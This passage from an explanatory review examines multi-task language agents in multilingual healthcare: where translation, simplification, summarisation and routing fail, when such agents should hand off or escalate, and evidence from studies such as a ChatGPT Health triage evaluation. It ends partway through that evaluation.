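# Bounded agency in multi-task language agents: which tasks to combine, when to hand off and when to escalate

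## What a multi-task language agent does, and what it means to bound it

A multi-task language agent is an AI system that performs several language tasks in sequence and can act on the result, for example by sending a message or placing a case in a queue. Most run on a large language model, a program that is trained on vast amounts of text and can translate, summarise or rewrite as instructed. They are useful in hospitals, courts and public offices, which serve many people whose language the staff do not speak. Bounded agency means limiting in advance which tasks an agent may do, which actions it may take and when it must stop.

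### One message, six steps

Suppose a woman who takes a blood thinner writes to her hospital in Vietnamese through its patient portal. She says she has taken two tablets a day instead of one and her stool has turned black. She asks whether she should still come for her blood test on Thursday. Too much blood thinner can cause bleeding, and black stool can be a sign of bleeding in the stomach, so someone needs to act today. Nobody on duty reads Vietnamese. An agent takes the message through six steps.

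| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect the language | The message as she typed it | A label: Vietnamese |
| 2. Translate | The Vietnamese text and the label | "I have taken two tablets of my blood thinner a day instead of one. My stool has turned black. Should I still come for my blood test on Thursday?" |
| 3. Summarise for a nurse | The English translation | "On a blood thinner, double dose taken. Black stool." |
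| 4. Route | The summary | A recipient and an urgency: triage nurse, now |
| 5. Draft a plain-language reply | The summary and the hospital's guidance on bleeding | "Black stool can be a sign of bleeding. Please go to the emergency department now. Bring your tablets." |
| 6. Translate back | The English reply | The Vietnamese text that she reads |

*Artificial intelligence language technologies in multilingual healthcare* (Briva-Iglesias, 2026) describes a nearly identical chain as a natural job for such agents, because patients who do not share a language with their clinicians often need a series of actions rather than a single translated text.

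An intermediate output is text that one step produces and the next step uses. In this chain, the nurse may see only the output of step 3 and the patient sees only the output of step 6, so neither can check the other end of the chain. If step 2 omits the black stool, no later step can restore it.

### What each task may change

The four basic tasks differ in what the agent may change. Translation changes the language and should change nothing else. Simplification changes the wording, so that "gastrointestinal haemorrhage" becomes "bleeding in your stomach or bowel". Summarisation reduces the amount of content. Routing, which means deciding which person, team or queue receives a case and how urgently, changes what happens to the person the case is about.

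These definitions matter because the same behavior can be correct in one task and a failure in another. The summary in the table leaves out the question about Thursday, which is reasonable for a nurse who must act within minutes, but a translation that left it out would be wrong. The output of routing is an action, so a message sent to the appointments queue may wait until morning however good its English is. Drafting the reply at step 5 does not fit neatly under any of the four, because it adds content that the patient never wrote and then simplifies it.

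Briva-Iglesias argues that an agent connected to a portal or to health records should not treat these tasks as interchangeable, since their risks differ. The review also links translation with plain-language rewriting, because a patient may not be able to follow even an accurate translation. So the tasks need separate limits even when a patient needs several at once.

The separation between tasks is easy to lose when one language model does all the work, because a small change in the instruction, or in how the model responds to it, can turn one task into another. Briva-Iglesias uses the term "silent task expansion" for one result, in which a tool that people take for a translation assistant starts to summarise, simplify or prioritise without the user fully noticing. Suppose the nurse opens a pane with the heading "Translation" and reads, "Patient made a mistake with her tablets, has stomach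 trouble and asks about Thursday's blood test." This is a summary in fluent English, and it has reduced the black stool to stomach trouble. If the heading had been "Summary", the nurse might have opened the full text. Instead, she believes she has already read it, and she cannot read the Vietnamese original to find the error.

### Handing off, abstaining, escalating

A hand-off is a recorded transfer of a case, and of responsibility for it, to a person or another component. For example, the agent hands off the message when it places it in a nurse's queue and logs that the nurse is now responsible for it. Hand-offs are a normal part of the chain, even when nothing has gone wrong.

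An agent abstains when it declines to give an output. It might withhold a translation because one phrase is too uncertain, or draft no reply at all. Abstaining does not by itself pass the task to anyone else. If the agent abstains on a Friday evening and no one learns of it, a patient with ongoing bleeding gets no response.

Escalation is a hand-off to a person with more competence or authority. It happens when the system is uncertain or when a fixed rule requires it. A hard trigger is a rule that forces escalation no matter how confident the system is. For this patient, a sensible hard trigger would send every message that mentions both a blood thinner and a possible sign of bleeding straight to a nurse.

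Human interpreters routinely do much of this. In *Toward Machine Interpreting*, Sperber, de Seyssel and colleagues (2025) drew on interpreting studies to work out what speech translation systems lack. Interpreters ask the speaker to clarify, tell listeners when they are unsure of a word, and can refuse to interpret if the sound is too poor. Current speech translation systems can take very few such actions.

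The same paper cites a definition of agency that applies to machines as well as people, as the capacity to perform activities in an environment according to certain objectives. A system's agency then depends on which actions it can perform, how free and varied those actions are, and how far it can influence others. A hospital can restrict each of these, for example by letting the agent fill two queues but never close a case, choose among approved replies but not compose one, or write to nurses but not to patients. Bounding an agent does not always mean giving it less to do. Asking a question and declining to answer are also actions, and removing them reduces a system's agency but makes it more dangerous.

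### The question Briva-Iglesias posed

Briva-Iglesias, a translation researcher at Dublin City University, published the review in May 2026 and closed it with seven "grand challenges" for AI language tools in multilingual healthcare. The third is "bounded agency and safe failure". A single system may translate, simplify, summarise, prioritise and route, and in high-stakes settings Briva-Iglesias considers that "too much responsibility for an unbounded tool". The research agenda that follows has four parts, and each has a plain counterpart in the blood-thinner case:

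- Which tasks can one system safely combine? Perhaps the component that translates the message should not also decide how urgent it is.
- Where must there be an explicit hand-off? A nurse could take over before step 4, or only approve the reply before it goes out.
- How should uncertainty lead to abstention or escalation? The system may be sure of "two tablets" and unsure of "black".
- How can intermediate outputs stay visible for review? Briva-Iglesias suggests quality estimation, which predicts how good a translation is without a reference translation to compare it with. The nurse would see the full translation beside the summary, with the doubtful phrase marked.

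The review also proposes safeguards, including separate thresholds for each task, intermediate outputs that staff can edit, displays of where information came from, and a human fallback. Briva-Iglesias reports no trial comparing agents with and without these safeguards, and describes the review as a narrative synthesis, not a systematic search. The review is useful here for how it frames the problem, especially its test for human oversight, which is whether people are "genuinely positioned to detect and correct consequential failure". Oversight by a nurse who reads no Vietnamese and sees only a summary does not meet this test.

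Boundaries can delay care, a drawback the review acknowledges less directly. Agents appeal to hospitals because they combine tasks that different people now do at different hours, which keeps patients waiting. Every compulsory hand-off brings back some of that wait. For a patient who may be bleeding, waiting for an interpreter who starts work at eight the next morning could do more harm than a mediocre translation now.

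### How little evidence there is from real use

Briva-Iglesias found that research on agentic workflows, in which AI systems combine language tasks with planning, retrieval or routing, offers more evidence of potential than of working multilingual deployments. Much of that judgement rests on a systematic review by Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025), *Large language models in real-world clinical workflows*, which searched the literature up to April 2025 and found only four peer-reviewed studies of language models in live clinical care.

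One team extracted data from records at a Chinese hospital. Another randomised 2,164 outpatients at two medical centres to reception by nurses alone or by nurses with a chatbot built on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The share of repeated questions was 3.2% with the chatbot and 14.4% without it. A third team gave people in group therapy a support tool based on GPT-4. The fourth had GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 draft replies to patients' messages, and clinicians used 20% of the drafts on average. This last study covers only step 5 of the example. None of the four tested a chain from translation to routing, and newer models have long since replaced the ones they used.

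The literature has grown since then, but this gap remains. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (2026) covers more than 200 studies and reports that relatively few systems have been evaluated in real clinical settings. In *Ethical Risks of Medical AI Agents and a Governance Framework*, a systematic review from the same year, only 12 of the 58 sources count as core evidence on agents. *AI agents in clinical practice* (Xu, Ko and Kvedar, 2026) found that early deployments were mostly in administrative work.

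*Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes perhaps the closest thing to a multi-task agent in daily hospital use, an assistant based on the model Qwen3-235B and built into the records system of a university hospital in Brussels. In a one-month pilot, 28 physicians held 482 conversations with it, most often to summarise, find information or draft notes. This is an easier case than that of a nurse reading what she assumes is a translation, because a physician who asks for a summary knows that the output is a summary.

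Some of the thinness comes from how "agentic" is defined. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, another 2026 review, reserves the term for systems that plan towards a goal, keep track of context, choose tools and adapt to what they observe. A multi-step language-model pipeline does not qualify on its own. The six-step chain can send a bleeding patient to the wrong queue, but a search for "agents" might miss it because its steps run in a fixed order.

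Published research also lags behind use. In *Evidence Report for the NHS*, do Carmo (2025) found that Britain's health service already uses machine translation such as Google Translate for clinical and non-clinical purposes, mostly ad hoc and with little sign of a strategy.

### Where the tools are in use, and what people have without them

The case for these tools depends heavily on the service patients get now. Rotenstein, Hardy and colleagues (2025), in *Patient-Physician Messaging by Race, Ethnicity, Insurance Type, and Preferred Language*, studied about 1.27 million message threads from 2021 at Mass General Brigham, a large health system in Massachusetts. Clinic staff there usually screen messages first, a job that a routing agent would take over. The median wait for a first reply was 8.4 hours for patients who preferred Spanish and 4.0 hours for those who preferred English. These wait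 times are not adjusted for the patient's clinic or for when the message was sent. Among patients with a primary care visit that year, 17% of those who preferred Spanish sent a message, compared with 44% of those who preferred English.

The woman in the example might not get past the login page. *Language Barriers and Access to Hospital Patient Portals in the US* (Chen, Watanabe and colleagues, 2025) examined the portals of 511 hospitals, all in counties with many residents who speak limited English. It found that 29.4% of the login pages were in English only and 10.9% were in three or more languages. Vietnamese is one of the three most common languages among Americans with limited English, but it is not among the portal languages the paper lists.

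Spanish-speaking caregivers in *Understanding language barriers within patient portals* ran text through translation software or asked their children and relatives to translate it. *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* cites a study in which only 8% of patients who preferred another language received discharge instructions in that language. An agent should be compared with a professional interpreter where the patient would have had one, and elsewhere with a free translation app, a child translating or no translation at all.

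The tools that hospitals were using or testing in 2026 mostly covered one or two of the six steps. In June, Monash Health, one of Australia's largest health services, was trialling real-time translation across its Melbourne hospitals and clinics, starting with ten languages (Lagonsin, 2026, *Monash Health trials Heidi AI translation in hospitals*). About 45% of its patients speak a language other than English at home. Professional interpreters still have a critical role, especially in complex care and sensitive conversations, according to Monash Health's *Partnering to develop and rollout world-leading AI language translation tool in hospitals*.

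Wondaa, an AI interpreter used in England, has a more explicit boundary. The interpreting company Word360 worked with Walsall Healthcare NHS Trust on the product, which is for routine exchanges such as confirming details and managing appointments. Staff can escalate from it directly to a qualified interpreter, according to the company release in PharmiWeb, *Word360 Launches Wondaa, an AI Interpreter Improving Multilingual Communication Across the NHS* (2026).

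In California, where the law still requires qualified human interpreters for clinical care, hospitals have started by using AI to draft written translations. Haynes (2026), in *AI and Language Access in Health Care*, describes how interpreters at Children's Hospital Los Angeles now review AI translations of discharge papers. This has cut their work on each discharge from about two hours to between five and ten minutes. Contra Costa Health, which has 11 full-time interpreters for more than a dozen languages, is piloting similar drafts. The drafts help with educational and administrative material, but the county still struggles to cover nights and rare languages such as Khmu.

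Some of the interest, in hospitals and elsewhere, comes from wanting to save money. In July, Murphy (2026) reported in *Courts Service considers implementing AI translators in bid to save money* that Ireland's Courts Service, which spends about €4 million a year on translation and interpreting, is considering AI translators to reduce costs.

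## How translation, simplification and summarisation fail

Most studies of these tools' errors cover one task at a time. The evidence is strongest for translation, because researchers can compare machine output with professional translations and ask reviewers how much harm each error could do. Studies of simplification usually measure readability and less often check whether the simplified text is still accurate. Summaries are harder to judge because every summary leaves something out, and reviewers must decide which omissions matter.

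### Translation

Some translation errors are obvious to readers, but omissions can be impossible to notice from the translation alone. Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*, studied the written advice that families take home from Seattle Children's Hospital. In one example, an instruction to check the position of a nasogastric tube, which carries food through the nose to the stomach, told parents to check the "test tube" instead. In another, a notice to expect changes in sensation after surgery became "changes in poetry". A third translation left out the sentence about taking rescue medication when the child feels unwell. Parents who read about poetry will suspect a mistake, but nothing in the third translation would tell them that a sentence is missing.

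A lost "not" or a wrong dose can make an instruction dangerous, but wrong terms seem to be more common. In *Fluent but not fail-safe*, Seibold, Leichenich and colleagues (2026) used DeepL to translate 310 German radiology reports into English in January 2026, and eight radiologists corrected the translations. DeepL translated "Mehrsklerosierung", which describes bone that has become denser, as "multiple sclerosis", a disease of the nervous system. It also named the wrong joint in a foot. In a side comparison of several systems on 30 of the reports, the recurrent errors mostly involved abbreviations, terminology, anatomy and diagnosis. The systems also made errors in negation, in follow-up advice and by confusing left and right, but less often.

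Machine translation works best for Spanish. *Evaluating a Large Language Model in Translating Patient Instructions to Spanish* (Ray, Kats and colleagues, 2025) compared professional and GPT-4o translations of 20 sets of personalised paediatric instructions from a large US medical centre. Three professional medical translators scored both versions from 0 to 100 using Multidimensional Quality Metrics, a framework for classifying each error by type and severity. The average scores differed by 1.6 points, within the 5-point margin the researchers had set in advance for equivalence. GPT-4o made fewer mistranslations, and the translators preferred its version in 52% of their ratings.

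Equivalent averages do not rule out rare, dangerous errors. Even if none of the 20 files had contained one, the true rate could be as high as about 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. In a larger pilot, *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, physicians and medical interpreters reviewed 100 translations by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. They found the translations clinically acceptable and flagged one for further review because Spanish vocabulary differs between regions. If none of the 100 contained a dangerous error, the true rate could be as high as about 3%, by the same calculation.

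Martos and colleagues tested machine translation in four languages. They divided 34 instructions that the hospital had issued into 148 sections of roughly 30 to 80 words, and obtained a professional and a machine translation of each. Other professional translators then scored every section without knowing whether a professional or a machine had translated it. An error counted as clinically significant if it could harm the patient or impair or delay care.

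| Language | Sections with a significant error: machine | Sections: professional | Whole instructions with a significant error: machine | Whole instructions: professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Simplified Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

The study tested whether the machine was "non-inferior", meaning that any shortfall was smaller than 0.2 points on a 5-point scale, even after allowing for chance. In Spanish, the machine met this standard for error severity and for adequacy, which covers accuracy and completeness. It narrowly missed the standard for meaning and clearly missed it for fluency. In the other three languages, it failed on all four measures.

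Families receive whole instructions, so the last two columns of the table are closer to their experience. With an error rate of 7% per section, 8 of the 34 Spanish machine translations contained at least one significant error, compared with 4 of the 34 professional translations. That difference was not statistically significant, but a study of 34 documents could easily miss a real one. Professional translation was also far from perfect, with at least one significant error in 20 of the 34 Chinese instructions.

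Ray and Martos agree on Spanish, but they tested different technology. The Seattle hospital used Azure AI Translator, which Microsoft built specifically for translation. The hospital's informatics leaders preferred it to a large language model because they feared hallucinations, which are fluent statements with no basis in the source. The Somali result therefore does not show how GPT-4o, let alone a model from 2026, would handle Somali.

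Some evidence suggests that language models have the same weakness in a milder form. The review *Beyond translation* describes a 2025 study by Kong and colleagues in which ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate each translated more than 90% of sentences accurately into Spanish and Chinese. For Russian the figures were about 89% and 80%, and up to 6% of the instruction sets contained potentially harmful errors. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT, Google Translate, and UD Talk for Chinese-to-Japanese Translation* cites Rao and colleagues, who found ChatGPT better than Google Translate in Spanish but worse in Vietnamese, and poor in Russian. In *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, however, professional translators found no potentially harmful errors in ChatGPT-4's Albanian, Portuguese or Vietnamese translations. They found some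 in the Albanian and Portuguese translations from Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate, mainly in abbreviations and explanations of the diagnosis. That study used only four texts of 65 to 109 words each.

The Chinese figures from Kong and Martos seem contradictory partly because the two studies counted different units of text. If one sentence in ten contains an error and the errors fall at random, about a third of four-sentence sections will contain at least one. A hospital that compares products by their published accuracy needs to know whether each figure refers to sentences, sections or documents.

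Translation is usually worst for low-resource languages, which have little digital text to train on. It is also harder between languages with very different sentence structures, such as English and Chinese. Extra training might help, but it is not equally available for all languages. The Seattle team gave its system 1,917 approved Spanish documents, 433 Vietnamese and 216 Chinese, but Microsoft had not enabled extra training for Somali. Bilingual staff judged that the extra documents improved only the Vietnamese output.

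Speech shows a similar pattern. In a March 2026 preprint, *There's not an APP for That*, Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues took 14 passages of doctors' speech from recorded outpatient visits. They compared translations into six languages by qualified medical interpreters and by Google Translate, with an investigator speaking the passages into the app. Other translators put the results back into English, and a clinician judged whether the differences mattered, without knowing which version was which. The clinician found clinical errors in 28 of the app's 84 translations (33.3%) and in 4 of the interpreters' 84 (4.8%). The app's error rate was 14.3% in Spanish and Vietnamese and 42.9% in Amharic, Arabic, Burmese and Swahili.

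The gap is wide enough to take seriously, but the exact figures are unreliable. Translating the output back into English can add errors or hide real ones, and each language had only 14 passages. The Burmese counts also seem inconsistent. The paper reports eight passages with clinical errors but only four with language errors, although the clinician was supposed to review only passages that already contained a language error. In Amharic, the interpreters made language errors in more passages than the app did (nine against six) but clinical errors in slightly fewer (three against four), a reminder that wording can be clumsy without being dangerous.

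Only someone who reads both languages and has both texts can reliably catch a translation error. When a doctor's discharge instructions are translated into Somali for a patient, the doctor cannot read the translation and the patient does not know what the original said. When a patient's message is translated for a nurse, as with the woman on a blood thinner, the nurse reads plausible English and has no reason to doubt it.

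### Simplification

A simplified text fails if it drops something the reader needs, adds something the source does not support, or falsely reassures the reader. Suppose the hospital tells patients on blood thinners to get emergency care if they have black stool, and the simplified version reads, "Dark stools can happen with some medicines. See a doctor if you feel unwell." This is easy to read, and it is true that some medicines, such as iron tablets, can darken stool, but a patient on a blood thinner who feels fine would stay at home.

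In *Improving the Understandability of Clinical Guidelines*, Jones, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi (2026) used GPT-4 to rewrite 20 guidelines from the Injectable Medicines Guide, which nurses in Britain's health service use to prepare and give injections. They told the model to improve clarity without altering the content. Three intensive care pharmacists then compared the old and new versions of 153 subsections. At least one pharmacist found an omission in 30 subsections (20%), a change in meaning in 18 (12%) and an addition in 7 (5%).

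Some of the changes were serious. The model changed "hypotension" (low blood pressure) to "hypertension" (high blood pressure), and "mg/mL", a concentration, to "mg", an amount. In other cases it left out information about one of several doses, made a possible side effect sound probable, or softened a safety warning. Jones and colleagues do not give a separate rate for softened warnings, so the frequency of false reassurance is unknown.

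The pharmacists often disagreed about which subsections had a problem. Of the 55 omissions, additions and changes in meaning, 36 were flagged by only one of the three reviewers. All three agreed on eight omissions, and on none of the additions or changes in meaning. Some reviewers may have missed errors, or they may have differed over what was clinically relevant. Either way, a hospital that relied on one pharmacist would have let many of the 55 through.

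GPT-4's revisions carried this risk but made the guidelines only slightly easier to read. On the SMOG scale, which estimates the years of education a reader needs, the average fell from 12.3 to 12.0. Human authors who revised the same guidelines brought it down to 11.8. The pharmacists found GPT-4's version easier to understand in 26 of 60 ratings and the original easier in 11. They liked the shorter sentences and the bullet points, but noted that the model had sometimes shortened the text by leaving information out.

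More research exists on material for patients. *Automated Approaches of Text Simplification of Patient Education Materials* (Krenn, Loder and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 31 studies of language models that rewrote leaflets and web pages, with a search up to May 2025. The models usually improved readability scores but often missed the reading level researchers asked for. GPT-4 reached a sixth-grade level, which the American Medical Association recommends for patient materials, in 8 of 12 attempts, and a fifth-grade level (about age ten or eleven) in 2 of 7.

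Only 20 of the 31 studies in the review checked whether the simplified text was still correct and complete. Their accuracy estimates ranged from 48% to 100%, but they used different measures. The 48% comes from expert ratings of whether Gemini's output was accurate or suitable, whereas several studies of GPT-4 reported no factual errors. GPT-4's lowest result, 52%, came from the only study that looked solely at Spanish texts. One study is not enough to show that the language caused the low result, but 30 of the 31 studies used English material, so the high accuracy estimates are weak evidence about other languages.

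The researchers also set a low standard for completeness. In one study, 95% of GPT-4's outputs kept at least three quarters of the original information, compared with 68% of Gemini's. A text can meet that standard and still omit the line telling a patient when to go to hospital. No researchers in the review asked laypeople whether they understood the output, and none checked its grammar.

Rust, Frings and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of a large language model to simplify discharge summaries*, show that a choice of prompt can improve some qualities but not others. They had GPT-4o simplify 20 real German cardiology summaries twice, once from the full text and once section by section. Twelve physicians rated each version on four questions.

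| Physicians agreed that the text was | Full text at once | Section by section |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 85% of ratings | 80% |
| Complete | 78% | 92% |
| Harmless | 83% | 88% |
| Comprehensible for patients | 88% | 97% |

Working section by section seems to have made the summaries more complete and easier to follow, and perhaps slightly less correct, though none of these differences was statistically significant. It also made them far longer, with a median of 866 words, compared with 382 for the full-text versions and 287 for the originals. A patient might well prefer the shorter text, but only the physicians rated the summaries.

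A clinician who compares the simplified text with the original line by line has the best chance of finding these errors, although the pharmacists' disagreements suggest that one such reader is not enough. Patients have almost no chance of finding them, since people who need a simplified version cannot easily use the original, and a missing warning leaves no visible gap.

### Summarisation

Hospitals and public offices want summaries because their staff have too much to read. In *From Values to Benchmarks*, Samson, Gornishka and colleagues (2026) asked experts and users at the City of Amsterdam what they needed from language models. The two everyday uses that emerged were simplifying letters for residents and summarising large volumes of documents for civil servants. A model that summarises can leave out something important or invent something. Recent evidence suggests that omission is the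 bigger problem, although invention attracts more attention.

Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation*, used the records of 256 patients with acute poisoning at a hospital in Hubei, China. They gave the November 2025 versions of GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp each patient's earlier notes and had them write the record of a senior physician's first ward round. This task goes beyond summarising because the record also includes a diagnosis, a treatment plan and a prognosis. Three senior emergency physicians compared the models' records with those written by the hospital's own physicians, without knowing the source of each.

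| | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions per record | 1.45 | 1.62 | 0.68 |
| Inaccuracies per record | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| Fabrications per record | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Records with a potential for permanent harm or worse | 5 of 256 | 8 of 256 | 2 of 256 |

The models invented information about as often as the physicians did. DeepSeek attributed a superficial scratch on the arm of a patient with depression to a skin condition that appeared nowhere in the notes. The scratch may have been self-harm, but a reader of the record would not have known to ask about it. Physicians recorded blood pressure drugs that nobody gave. But the models left out more than twice as much relevant information as the physicians did, including changes in vital signs and abnormal findings from abdominal examinations.

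Zhu and colleagues report that the difference in high-harm records is statistically significant, but a standard chi-square test on the three counts in the table gives a p-value of about 0.16, so chance could explain it. The excess of omissions is much larger and is based on hundreds of errors rather than fifteen records.

AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note, combine speech recognition with summarisation. Briva-Iglesias describes several studies from 2024 and 2025 in which clinicians reported less burnout, a lighter workload or less time spent writing notes. Studies that examined the content of the notes were less reassuring. Lukac and colleagues found only modest time savings and occasional clinically significant inaccuracies. Wang and colleagues showed that a fluent note can still contain errors in transcription, in who said what and in the patient's medication.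 Clinicians can catch many of these errors if they read the draft while they still remember the consultation.

The UK Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers a tool that summarises asylum interview transcripts for the officials who decide the claims. A summary could omit the detail on which a claim for protection depends. The pilots ran from May to December 2024, and the summaries saved an average of 23 minutes per case, according to EIN, an information service on immigration law.

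According to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, technical specialists checked every summary before a caseworker saw it and removed 9% because they were inaccurate or had information missing. Among users who worked with the remaining summaries, 23% said they were not fully confident in them. The 9% figure counts a wrong date the same as a missing account of torture, and the 23% figure measures users' confidence rather than the summaries' accuracy. The Home Office found the faulty summaries only because specialists reviewed all of them. If a wider roll-out dropped that review and the error rate stayed the same, about one summary in eleven would reach a caseworker with inaccurate or missing information.

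In April 2026 a member of parliament asked how the Home Office keeps inaccurate or incomplete summaries away from caseworkers. The minister, Norris (2026), in *Asylum*, answered in part that decision makers cannot use the summarising tool to decide a claim and that it only aids their work. But a caseworker who relies on the summary may still decide without a fact that the tool left out. A related objection, in a legal opinion that EIN reported, is that the tools do more than index or organise existing information, because they create new text for the decision maker to consider.

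A caseworker can find an omission by reading the full transcript. But caseworkers save the 23 minutes by reading less of it, so the more time a summary saves, the less likely they are to notice what is missing. The applicant knows what they said at the interview and could spot a gap quickly if shown the summary in a language they read.

### Why fluent text hides errors

How well a text reads is a poor guide to its accuracy when a language model wrote it. People often rely on this shortcut, which is reasonable for human writing because a writer who handles medical language well usually knows some medicine. But language models build text from likely sequences of words, so their mistakes also tend to be likely sequences of words. For example, a model may mistranslate "Mehrsklerosierung" as "multiple sclerosis", which is a far more familiar phrase than the correct English and plausible in a radiology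 report.

Poor fluency can protect the reader. The Somali machine translations in the Seattle study scored only 2.08 out of 5 for fluency, so a Somali-speaking parent would probably have seen that something was wrong and asked for help. A newer system might produce much better Somali with fewer errors, but the remaining errors would be harder to spot. Readers also cannot rely on a more accurate model to flag gaps in its knowledge. When Samson and colleagues tested more than 30 models in Dutch, the most accurate were not necessarily the ones that did this.

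Overall quality scores can hide errors for the same reason. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, DeepSeek had the highest average score, 24.14 out of 25 against 23.86 for the physicians, but made the most errors per record. In the radiology study, 65% of the ratings called DeepL's translations good or excellent, including some for reports with clinically important mistakes. The eight radiologists barely agreed on their scores, with agreement of 0.078 on a standard measure where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. They agreed much more closely on which words to correct. Hospitals that want to check a tool would probably learn more by having experts mark the errors than by asking them for a score out of five.

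Automatic comparisons can also miss errors, because changing a single word hardly affects a score averaged over a whole document. Jones and colleagues calculated how closely each rewritten guideline matched its original in meaning, on a scale from 0 to 1. The guideline for the heart drug amiodarone scored 0.95, yet it was among the four with the most problems. The one for the epilepsy drug levetiracetam scored slightly lower, at 0.92, and no pharmacist found anything wrong with it.

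### Why readability and accuracy need separate scores

Readability formulas do not measure meaning at all. One of the most widely used, the Flesch-Kincaid Grade Level, estimates the US school grade a reader needs from two averages:

Grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

The patient on a blood thinner could be told "Do not take ibuprofen with this drug" or "You can take ibuprofen with this drug". Each instruction has seven words and ten syllables, so both get a readability score of 4.0, which is easy enough for a nine-year-old. Ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding, so the first instruction is sound, but following the second could put the patient in hospital. A hospital that accepted simplified texts on readability alone would have no reason to prefer the first.

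A combined score would not solve this, because a large gain in readability could outweigh a reversed warning. Reviewers should score accuracy separately, which requires comparing the output with the source, and record how harmful each error is. Martos and colleagues scored translations separately for fluency, adequacy, meaning and severity. An average of the four scores would have been about 4.4 out of 5 for the machine's Spanish and 4.5 for the professionals'. It would not have shown that most of the difference was in fluency, or that the machine and professional translations had clinically significant errors in the same share of sections.

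Even a readable and accurate text may not be understandable. Krenn and colleagues found four studies that examined all three qualities. GPT-4 improved readability in 9 of 9 analyses and made no factual errors in 6 of 6, but experts judged the result understandable for patients in only 3 of 6. Experts are also poor judges of what laypeople understand, so the only convincing test is to ask patients who have read the text what they would do next.

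The table sets out the most serious of the common errors in each task and who is in a position to find it.

| Task | Worst common error | Who can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | A wrong term or a missing instruction in text that otherwise reads normally | Someone who reads both languages and has both texts. A patient may notice nonsense but not an omission. |
| Simplification | A warning that the model has dropped or softened | A clinician or pharmacist who compares the new text with the original line by line, and preferably two of them. The patient cannot. |
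| Summarisation | A missing finding or fact that would have changed the decision | Someone who has read the full source, or the person the summary is about, if they can see and read it. |

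## Routing: when a language tool starts making decisions

Someone who has the source text can find the errors in a translation, simplification or summary. Routing produces a decision about a person, so a routing error may leave no faulty text to find. If the agent translates the message about black stool perfectly but sends it to the appointments desk, the triage nurse never sees it.

Routing errors also differ in how much harm they do. Over-triage gives a case more urgency than it needs, which takes up a nurse's time and keeps other patients waiting. Under-triage gives a case less urgency than it needs, which can be fatal for a patient who is bleeding. Overall accuracy gives both errors the same weight. If 20 messages in 1,000 are emergencies, a router that marks everything as routine is 98% accurate and misses all 20. More useful measures are sensitivity, the share of real emergencies the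 system flags, and specificity, the share of other messages it correctly does not flag.

### How sorting by topic becomes sorting by urgency

Sorting messages by topic looks like clerical work. The system decides whether a message is about billing, the pharmacy or an appointment, and if it sends a bill to the pharmacy by mistake, the pharmacy forwards it to the right office. Sorting by urgency means deciding how long a patient can safely wait, and giving a tool that task can change its legal status.

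In practice, sorting messages by topic also partly determines how soon they are read, because staff check some queues more often than others. A nurse may check the symptoms queue every hour, while the appointments desk closes at five. The woman on a blood thinner wrote about a medicine, a symptom and an appointment in one message, so how long she waits depends on which topic label the agent picks.

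Research on patient messages also moves from sorting text to making decisions. *Secure Patient Messaging in Ophthalmology* sorted eye patients' portal messages by topic and suggested that the method could route urgent ones, such as those about acute vision changes, to clinicians in real time. But a topic like "vision problems" would cover both a patient who wants new glasses and one whose retina is detaching. A similar study, *Unseen Insights*, acknowledges that it did not analyse urgency and could not tell how staff had triaged each message. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automating Outpatients’ Message Classifications* has a safer design because it treats urgency as a separate task with its own prompt, so a hospital can at least measure how often the urgency label is wrong.

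### The ChatGPT Health evaluation

ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026, advises people directly and does not place them in a hospital's queue. Like a router, though, it has to judge how soon someone needs care. Ramaswamy and colleagues published the first independent safety evaluation of the tool in *Nature Medicine* in February. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes how the team wrote 60 scenarios across 21 specialties and three physicians set the correct urgency for each. The team ran every scenario under 16 conditions, producing 960 responses. The conditions varied the patient's race and gender, barriers such as a lack of insurance, and whether someone played down the symptoms.

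ChatGPT Health did well on textbook emergencies such as stroke, but it under-triaged 52% of emergencies. It also over-triaged 65% of non-urgent cases, according to the American Academy of Family Physicians' *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*. When someone in the scenario minimised the symptoms, the odds of a shift towards less urgent advice were almost 12 times as high, according to Epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026). In one asthma scenario, the tool identified early signs of respiratory failure in its explanation but advised waiting. Staff would not see that contradiction if a hospital system passed on only the urgency level.

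The 52% rate comes from just four scenarios, on which the tool made errors in 33 of 64 responses, according to *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026). Two of the scenarios describe an asthma attack and two describe diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The asthma pair accounts for 28 of the 33 errors, and the clinician who checked the replication did not agree that these patients had to go to an emergency department. None of the four scenarios describes a stroke, so the tool's success with stroke did not count towards the rate.

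Fraile Navarro and colleagues then gave six models (GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro) the original 60 scenarios, without the 16 variations. With the original prompt, 81.8% of their answers were within the range the physicians had accepted, compared with 80.0% for ChatGPT Health on the same 60 scenarios. On the four emergency scenarios, the result depended heavily on the answer format.

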